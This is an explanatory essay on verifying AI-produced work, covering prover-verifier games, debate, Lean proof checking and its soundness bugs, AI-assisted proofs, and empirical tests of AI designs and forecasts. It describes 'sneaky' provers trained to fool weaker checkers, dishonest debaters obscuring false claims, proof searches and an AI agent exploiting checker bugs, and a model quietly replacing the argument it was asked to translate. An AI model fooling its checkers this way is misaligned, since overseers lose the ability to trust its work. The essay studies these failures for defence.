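A producer can often make a solution easier to check by presenting it differently. The simplest change is to break an argument into steps small enough to judge one at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained one model to judge whole answers to competition mathematics problems and another, using about 800,000 human labels, to judge each step. When each model picked the best of many answers to a problem, the one that judged steps chose a correct answer 78% of the time, and the other 72%.

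A checker's occasional mistakes add up over a long argument. If a checker wrongly objects to 1% of good steps, it will raise at least one false objection in about 87% of correct 200-step arguments. A person must review each objection, though that is still less work than reviewing every step. Steps can also be too small to judge alone. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a programmer described getting lost when a colleague wrote the next piece of some code, but being able to review a whole finished feature quickly. Even then, the programmer could not tell whether the project needed the feature without the full plan.

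Producers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems whose answers were known. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process, so that it learned to reject the kinds of wrong solutions it had previously accepted.

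As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the process that makes good solutions clearer can also make bad ones more convincing. The method needs problems with known answers for training, and how well the resulting clarity carries over to unsolved problems is uncertain.

DeepSeek used a related method for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained a verifier to find faults in written proofs, and a second checker to detect when the verifier reported faults that weren't there. It then rewarded the prover for proofs that passed and for pointing out faults in its own work. With a lot of computing power at the time of use, the prover scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. This is good evidence that an AI verifier can help a prover improve, but it is less informative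 about whether a weaker reader could catch the prover's remaining mistakes.

Debate sets two models against each other in front of a judge who knows less than either. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Suppose one model claims that a chess position is winning. A full proof would have to answer every possible reply, but in a debate the other model picks only the reply it considers strongest. The first model answers, and they continue until the position is simple enough for the judge to assess. The first model always has a good answer if its claim is true; otherwise, the second can steer the game to a position that shows the claim is false. The judge sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of play, and can trust the result only if both models play well.

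*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges could rely on the quotations, but they may have no similarly reliable evidence when the dispute is about a long calculation or an unfamiliar idea.

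A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into so many plausible pieces that its opponent can detect that something is wrong but cannot find the false piece. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) addressed this by requiring the opponent only to estimate how likely each piece is to be true. The first debater then has to dispute one of those estimates. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The theorem applies to idealised debaters, but two real models may overlook the same flaw, and the judge would then hear no objection to it.

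### Sorting a claim by its check

The quickest way to judge how easily a claim can be checked is to ask what would happen if it were false. Multiplying the numbers immediately exposes a false factorisation. A faulty bridge design might fail in a load test, or only after 30 years of rust. If nobody can describe an observation that would count against a claim, it has no agreed test, even if several experts approve it.

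Many solutions involve more than one kind of claim, and it is best to consider separately how each can be checked. "This code returns a correctly sorted list" can be formally proved, "it is faster than the old code" needs repeated timings, and "our customers will prefer it" may take months to find out. A strong check on one claim is no reason to check the others less carefully.

| Best available check | Example | What the recipient can do | What may still be wrong |
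|---|---|---|---|
| Short certificate | Factors of a number, the Jacobian counterexample, a clock time that reproduces a seed | Repeat a short calculation, preferably with separately written software | The claim may be narrower than the question people care about |
| Formal proof | A theorem written in Lean | Run the proof checker and read the exact statement it accepted | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
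| Repeatable experiment | A faster program, a protein meant to bind to a target | Test it under new conditions that the producer did not choose | It may fail in conditions that nobody tried |
| Slow outcome | A bridge meant to last a century, a long-term investment plan | Start with a small or reversible use and monitor it | The failure may come too late to prevent harm |
| No agreed test | The best refrigerator for someone's long-term values, the most worthwhile research direction | Turn parts of the claim into testable ones and keep the rest open to revision | People may not notice that it has failed |

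## Checking a proof too long for anyone to read

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It combined about 250 pages of argument with about three gigabytes of computer code and data, and the *Annals of Mathematics* asked twelve referees to check it. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not confirm all the calculations and had run out of energy to try. The journal published the written argument in 2005.

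By then Hales had begun work on a formal proof, in which a program checks every step against the rules of logic. He and about 20 colleagues finished it in 2014. People no longer had to follow the calculations, but they still had to read the statement of the theorem and trust the checking program.

Even a proof that is not especially long can have few qualified readers. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked people who write formal proofs to check a result that nobody else was expert enough to vouch for. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it half a year later. They used the proof assistant Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

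Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that formalising a single textbook page could take days or weeks. AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce, and much longer. In July 2026 the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, listed a 1.2-million-line proof that Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false. Anyone who relies on such a proof needs to know which mistakes each check can catch.

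### How Lean checks a step

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", an author writes a function that swaps the two parts of a pair. The kernel, the small program that checks whether a proof is valid, confirms that the swapped pair has the right type. A proof of a hard theorem consists of a vast number of such steps.

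Most of Lean is outside the kernel, including programs called tactics, which build proofs so that people do not have to write every step. A faulty tactic usually does no harm because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Similarly, an AI model's wild guesses do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad ones.

A fault in the kernel is more serious. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Anyone who could prove False could prove any other statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Developers call a fault that makes False provable a soundness bug.

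### What each check rules out

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. The number of checks a recipient needs depends on where the proof came from. An honest author may make mistakes, while a malicious one may try to trick Lean, and the guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Such a proof can exploit a fault in Lean without any intent to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever Lean accepts will keep that proof too, just as other searches kept programs that exploited a faulty speed test.

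Suppose a machine produces a Lean proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The recipient should start by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. If the file defines "prime" to mean "odd", the theorem is trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean cannot detect the wrong definition, since the altered theorem is true.

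Lean's conventions can also make a statement mean something unexpected. Dividing by zero gives 0 in Lean, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A theorem may also have assumptions that nothing satisfies. Any claim about "every number that is both even and odd" is true, because no such number exists. A recipient can guard against this by also asking for a proof that at least one object meets the assumptions.

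The next step is to confirm that Lean has checked the theorem. When the kernel accepts a proof, tick marks appear beside the theorem in the editor. For a larger project, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises checking that the main file imports the file containing the theorem. Otherwise the project may build without errors only because Lean never checked the proof.

A theorem can get its ticks even if an earlier result it depends on has a gap, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. To find such gaps, the recipient can have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and a "sorry" will show up in that list. Three axioms are standard. Any other needs an explanation, because an author could add Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

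Code that runs while Lean builds a proof can interfere with Lean itself, for example by adding a theorem to the stored results without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel, but a determined attacker could still corrupt the stored files or the recipient's computer.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how misleading the ticks can be. The security company made Lean display them beside an obviously meaningless proof of the theorem. The fault was in how Lean handled text, and the kernel's logic was sound.

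Another tool, Comparator, checks proofs that the recipient does not trust. The recipient writes a "challenge" file containing the statement, with "sorry" where the proof should go. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. It then checks the data outside the sandbox, where the submitter's code cannot run. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the statement in the challenge, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. A file that redefined "prime" would fail, as long as the challenge used the right definition.

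Comparator can also pass the exported proof to several independently written kernels. If one kernel accepts the proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. Lean FRO (2026) notes that such conflicting results expose faults that neither kernel would reveal alone.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. It runs each on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel judged them all correctly. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, rejected every invalid proof, accepted 148 of the valid ones and declined the other two. One of the weaker checkers accepted six invalid proofs. Anyone can download most of the tests, so a perfect score is good evidence that a checker avoids known faults but weaker evidence that it avoids unknown ones.

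After all these checks, the recipient still assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, that Comparator and its sandbox work, that no bug affects every kernel and that the challenge means what its author intended.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as Lean code with a four-page note. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 201 days.

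The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of a complex number s is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

There is exactly one smooth way to extend this to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

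Alpöge started serious work on 6 October and reached the main breakthrough on 15 November. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge adapted a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a related result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many were needed. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

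Mathematicians could check the theorem without that description. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof the day after the release. By then, dozens of people had recompiled the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, which ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* covers up to 22 November.

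| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right theorem? | Two tools compared the statement with the definition in Mathlib | They matched exactly |
| Does the proof have gaps or extra assumptions? | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Does the published code produce this proof? | An isolated computer with no network connection rebuilt the project | More than 61.5 billion bytes came out identical |
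| Does Lean's kernel accept it? | Sutherland compiled every file | No errors in 175,187 files |
| Do other kernels accept it? | Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean checked it | All three did, in about 28 minutes for nanoda and 3 for con-leche |

Five files at first hit lean4lean's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

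Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a stronger safeguard than adding another ordinary kernel, but it is not absolute. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any such guarantee has to assume something beyond the logic it covers.

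People still have to read the statement. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value for every input, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

A reader also has to know that Mathlib's zeta function is the usual one. Its definition is technical, but Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties outside the point 1, so a reader can rely on those theorems and skip the definition. Sutherland used a similar idea when he tested whether the new proof could also yield other statements known to be equivalent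 to the hypothesis.

The formal statement of the hypothesis was also older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument. For a less famous problem, the same person often supplies both the proof and the formal statement. Someone else should then write the statement independently and compare the two versions.

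News reports need to be checked as carefully as the code. Several repeated Alpöge's remark that the written argument would fill 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Others reported that he had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The certified theorems cover that hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but some mathematicians use the name for a claim about a much wider family.

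Alpöge agreed with critics that the code was full of "garbage" and thought much of it might turn out to be unnecessary. Any unnecessary code makes the proof harder to study but does not make it invalid. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two more years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

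### When the checkers make a mistake

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of it. The file contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which skipped a necessary check when handling data types nested inside one another.

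Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. This showed that the fault was in Lean, because the argument still worked with the Collatz conjecture removed, and a real disproof would depend on facts about the conjecture. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

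Nanoda had a different bug, which someone else had recently reported and its developers had fixed. Kumar's file exploited both bugs, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, since two checkers with unrelated faults are unlikely to both accept a mistaken proof. They protect much less well against a search for proofs that exploit bugs in the checkers, because one proof can exploit a different bug in each. If each checker has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable bug, and their faults are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that two checkers both have one. Adding a third checker would lower the chance that all of them do to 0.1%.

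Different proof checkers sometimes share a bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes one that affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker. Both could treat a logical statement as ordinary data and so allow a forbidden operation, and both accepted the same invalid proof. Lean's developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have the bug.

The table compares this with four other soundness bugs that they fixed that summer.

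| Fix released | Fault in Lean | Which check was unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hostile code running alongside the kernel could make it accept a false theorem | Comparator, because it checks an exported copy |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some nested data types (the Collatz case) | Nanoda, once its own bug was fixed |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on what it had answered earlier | Nanoda |
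| 21 August | A memory counter could overflow on computers with at least 18 gigabytes free | Nanoda and other kernels that do not run on Lean's underlying software |
| 21 August | The kernel could mistake a statement for ordinary data | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |

No single check would have stopped all five. Comparator with only Lean's kernel was vulnerable to the Collatz trick, and adding nanoda would not have stopped the last bug in the table.

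AI systems helped to find several of these faults. With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found the one that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the August bug involving earlier answers. He reported it, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. The same ability could help a search to cheat or help developers to repair Lean first. Recipients therefore have a reason to keep the exported proof and check it again when checkers improve. Rechecking the Riemann proof takes minutes, so trust in an important theorem need not depend on how good the checkers were when it was released.

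People worried about this before AI made it urgent. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled a proposal for a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, which other users had immediately thought of many ways to cheat. Machine Logic points out that many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

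In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time under a smooth outside force. OpenAI released a long written paper together with a Lean proof. Lean can only check proofs written in its own formal language, so it had not checked the paper itself.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that it had not. They begin with a much simpler theorem:

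if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1

ChatGPT-6 was given a false proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem was true and Lean accepted the new proof, which was valid, but the proof the model had been asked to translate was still wrong.

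A correct argument can also change when a model translates it into Lean. For a symmetric square table of numbers A, the diagonal entries of A × A never add up to less than zero. The written proof of this first converted the table to a simpler form, but the model's Lean version skipped that step and used the fact that the total is a sum of squares.

The OpenAI paper contains a less obvious mismatch. One of its lemmas takes a function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined and applies an operation that undoes differentiation in one fixed direction. To bound the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs bounds on the first m + 5.

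Both numbers come from breaking F into waves. Each wave has a frequency k, and higher frequencies mean finer ripples. The paper's argument goes as follows:

- If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the height of the wave with frequency k is at most proportional to 1/|k|^(m+4).
- Undoing the derivative can enlarge that wave by a factor of up to about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of the result can enlarge it by a further |k|^m.

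Together these limit the wave with frequency k to a size of at most about 1/|k|³. On a square, the number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². Adding 1/r² over all r gives a finite sum, which is the bound the lemma needs. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/|k|⁴, which also has a finite sum.

The paper's estimate looks right, and anyone can confirm it by following those three steps. Lean did not check that estimate, however. It checked a weaker one, which requires five derivatives of F instead of four. The proof of the main theorem still works with the weaker estimate because F has derivatives of every order.

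Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a lemma that helps show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The written proof bounds a quantity involving pressure using one measure of how far apart the two solutions are. The Lean bound also involves how quickly the difference between them changes from place to place, and it is proved by another method, which uses an easier fact where the written proof cites an outside theorem. The two bounds are hard to compare, and neither can simply be substituted for the other.

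These differences arise from how a model produces a formal proof. It drafts Lean code, runs the checker, and revises the code until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the "results" in its papers, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every lemma. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but anyone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere, or to learn the method from the paper, has to check the paper as they would any other.

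They also prove that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts. It matters less for a particular paper, because readers can ask the author what a sentence means.

AI helped Bastounis and colleagues find the mismatches. ChatGPT-6 took just over three minutes to identify each of the two in the Navier–Stokes proof. The prompts mentioned a suspected mistranslation, which might have encouraged false alarms, but the researchers then compared the paper and code by hand. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid this work, since someone would still have to compare the translation with the paper.

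A better-organised formal proof would make the comparison easier. *Unit* (Coquand, 2026) presents a checker that reports which definitions it had to expand at each step. If a written proof describes a step as routine but the checker expands hundreds of definitions, a reader knows to examine that step. The checker also leaves out many features that save people typing in other proof assistants. Coquand thinks these features matter less when a machine writes the proof. Coquand notes that even when the report matches the written proof, the formal proof may use a different argument or the statement may be mistranslated.

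The Kepler proof also changed during formalization. The formal version followed a revised plan that divided space differently from the 1998 argument, so it confirmed Kepler's conjecture without checking line by line the pages that had exhausted the referees. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, began as code, with no full written argument. Rubinstein has since released a draft guide to its methods, which readers will have to check against the code or on its own merits.

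### Software that comes with a proof

Formal proofs can also show that a program behaves correctly, but only in the ways that someone has specified. De Moura (*Lean*, March 2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built the Lean version and proved it correct, and then reports an attempt to break it.

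The attempt turned up two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News comment. One came from a missing specification and allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker makes a program unusable. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the code needs to run, and let the program write beyond the memory it had reserved.

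Developers can easily leave something out of a specification. Suppose they prove that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. The proof covers every file that the program compressed, but an attacker can send a file that the program did not produce, perhaps one that makes the decompressor use all of a computer's memory. Ruling that out takes another theorem, such as one showing that memory use stays within a limit for any input.

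The commenter on Hacker News objected that nobody had found an error in the proved code, and that the runtime is separate from the kernel that checks proofs. The first point is right, and it is a considerable success for the proofs. But the official kernel also runs on Lean's runtime, and an attacker could have used the runtime's memory-counter bug, which developers fixed in August, to make that kernel accept a proof of False.

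Someone choosing verified software should therefore ask for its theorems in plain language, along with a list of their assumptions about the runtime, the compiler and the hardware. Anything the theorems leave out, such as speed, still needs testing.

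## Testing designs and predictions that cannot be proved

A formal proof can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but not that a drug will help patients or that a hurricane will turn north. Those claims depend on facts about the world, so people have to test them. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI now generates scientific ideas faster than researchers can check them. Researchers can't afford to run the best test on every idea, so they have to use cheaper tests to choose which candidates go on to the expensive ones.

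### From cheap tests to costly ones

Suppose a program designs a ventilation fan with oddly twisted blades and predicts that the fan will use much less power than an ordinary one. The table lists the available tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | For the fan | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by a different method | Work out the least power that any fan would need for the job | A mistake in the figures that both calculations use |
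| Simulation that the search did not use | Run the design through another developer's software | Effects that both simulators leave out, such as dust |
| Small physical trial | Build one fan and measure it in a wind tunnel | Wear, and differences between one copy and the next |
| Comparative trial | Fit the new fan in 20 buildings chosen at random and an ordinary one in 20 others | Rare or slow failures, and conditions unlike those in the trial |
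| Monitored use | Install more fans and record their power use and vibration | Anything the sensors do not measure; it also reveals some failures only after they have done harm |

Recalculating a program's result might take a minute. The power a fan delivers to the air is the flow multiplied by the pressure it works against, so a fan that moves 2 cubic metres a second against 150 pascals delivers 300 watts. If the program reports that the fan draws only 280 watts, the program has made a mistake.

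Simulating designs before building them saves money. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs are good and a physical trial costs £1,000. Building all of them would cost £1 million, or £100,000 for each good design. A simulation that costs £10 per design and passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones would cut the list to about 59. Simulating all 1,000 and building those 59 would cost about £69,000 and find nine good designs, at roughly £7,600 each.

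If a simulation wrongly rejects one good design in ten, that design is more likely to be an unfamiliar one, because simulators tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar designs. Building a few unfamiliar designs that narrowly failed the simulation can show whether it rejects too many good ones.

### Proteins that bind one time in nine

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6.2 model could design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger protein. The model received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code that generated shapes to fit them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that specialised biology models then helped supply the sequence of chemical building blocks for each shape and select candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets,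 according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

At a success rate of 11%, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, but someone who can test only one has an 89% chance of failure.

The average also combines targets with very different results. Eighteen of the hits were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. If Onava tested equal numbers of designs for each target, TrkA's hit rate was about 1 in 64, and a set of 20 TrkA designs would have had a 27% chance of including a hit. A laboratory with a new target does not know in advance what hit rate to expect.

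OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported higher binding rates. But a team can raise its rate by filtering designs more strictly before the test, or by counting weaker attachment as binding. A fair comparison would put both models' designs through the same filter and test.

GPT-6.2 did better when it started from something that already worked. It redesigned the loops that six known antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) showed binding. When it wrote new sequences for known minibinders, the binding rate ranged from 14% for one target to 85% for another.

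Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI points to a new shape for which the model wrote two sequences. The sequences differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. That is some evidence against copying, but searching protein databases for close matches would test for it more directly.

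A protein can also bind to its target without changing what the target does. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI* that researchers would still have to learn how selectively these proteins bind, how stable they are and what their biological effects are. Researchers cannot answer those questions with computer scores. In an article about an earlier protein model, OpenAI itself described computer-only tests as "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

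### A trial that did not need to explain the model

A comparative trial can show whether a machine helps even if nobody understands how it works. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers.

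Random assignment makes large groups similar in age, health and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the screening method is the likely cause.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
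| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening missed them. The trial mainly tested whether AI raised their rate by 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the trial ruled out a 20% rise. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes 1.

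These rates amount to only about 175 interval cancers in the whole trial. The trial could easily have missed a harm that affected one woman in 50,000. It also tested AI together with Swedish radiologists, so it is weaker evidence about the same software working alone, in another country or after a major update.

### Forecasts scored against events

A forecast is easier to test than a medical tool because forecasters can compare it with what actually happened. For a hurricane, they can measure the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, and the error in its predicted wind speed.

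Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that learned from global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses a grid of 28-kilometre squares, much coarser than meteorologists had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. It is still unclear why it does so well at that resolution, but forecasters can compare its errors with those of other models without knowing the answer.

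Past storms are a weaker test than future ones. Even if developers keep certain storms out of the training data, they may try several versions of a model on those storms and publish the best, but they cannot tune a forecast to a storm that has not formed. The US National Hurricane Center, which compares forecasts with what every storm did each year, used the model during the 2025 season. The model performed very well, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*. An early analysis reported by TechSpot had put it ahead of the center's official forecasts and of methods that blend several models.

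Probabilities need a different score. The model now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 200 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast is a 20% chance, and one storm cannot show whether that was right. Over many such forecasts, the winds should arrive about one time in five. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the winds do not arrive and 0.64 if they do. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest probability rather than exaggerating.

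A model can forecast well on average and still forecast rare events poorly. In 2025 the model predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, which helped the center warn people early. Storms like Melissa matter most, but there are few of them to test a model on.

### GNoME, the A-Lab and what counts as a new material

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new inorganic crystals, about 380,000 of them stable in theory, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). That November, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tries to make predicted materials. Robots mixed and heated powders, then took an X-ray pattern of the product. Software checked the pattern for the target material, and if it was missing, the lab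 tried another recipe. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. Much of their criticism concerned disorder. If a crystal contains two metals, the atoms may alternate in a fixed pattern or share the same positions at random. Standard calculations need a definite atom in every position, so databases of predicted materials contain the ordered versions. If a robot makes a disordered version, software looking for the ordered one can report it as new, even though chemists may have made it decades ago. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

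An ordered crystal often produces extra peaks in its X-ray pattern. But if two metals in the crystal have similar numbers of electrons, the patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look the same. Leeman and colleagues therefore recommend first trying to explain a sample with known materials, including leftover ingredients and contaminants. A good match with the predicted material is not enough if a known one would match as well.

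Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected the A-Lab paper. *Author Correction* explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The researchers rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

The paper now reports that the laboratory made 36 of 57 targets, and no longer claims that they were new to science. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which is reasonable for judging whether a robot can make roughly what someone asked for. By Leeman and colleagues' standard, though, a disordered product cannot confirm a new material if the material's order was the only new thing about it.

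Among the A-Lab's targets, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a compound's calculated stability and whether the laboratory could make it. Every attempt to make one target instead produced LaMnO₃, which was highly unstable according to the calculations, even though chemists had often made it.

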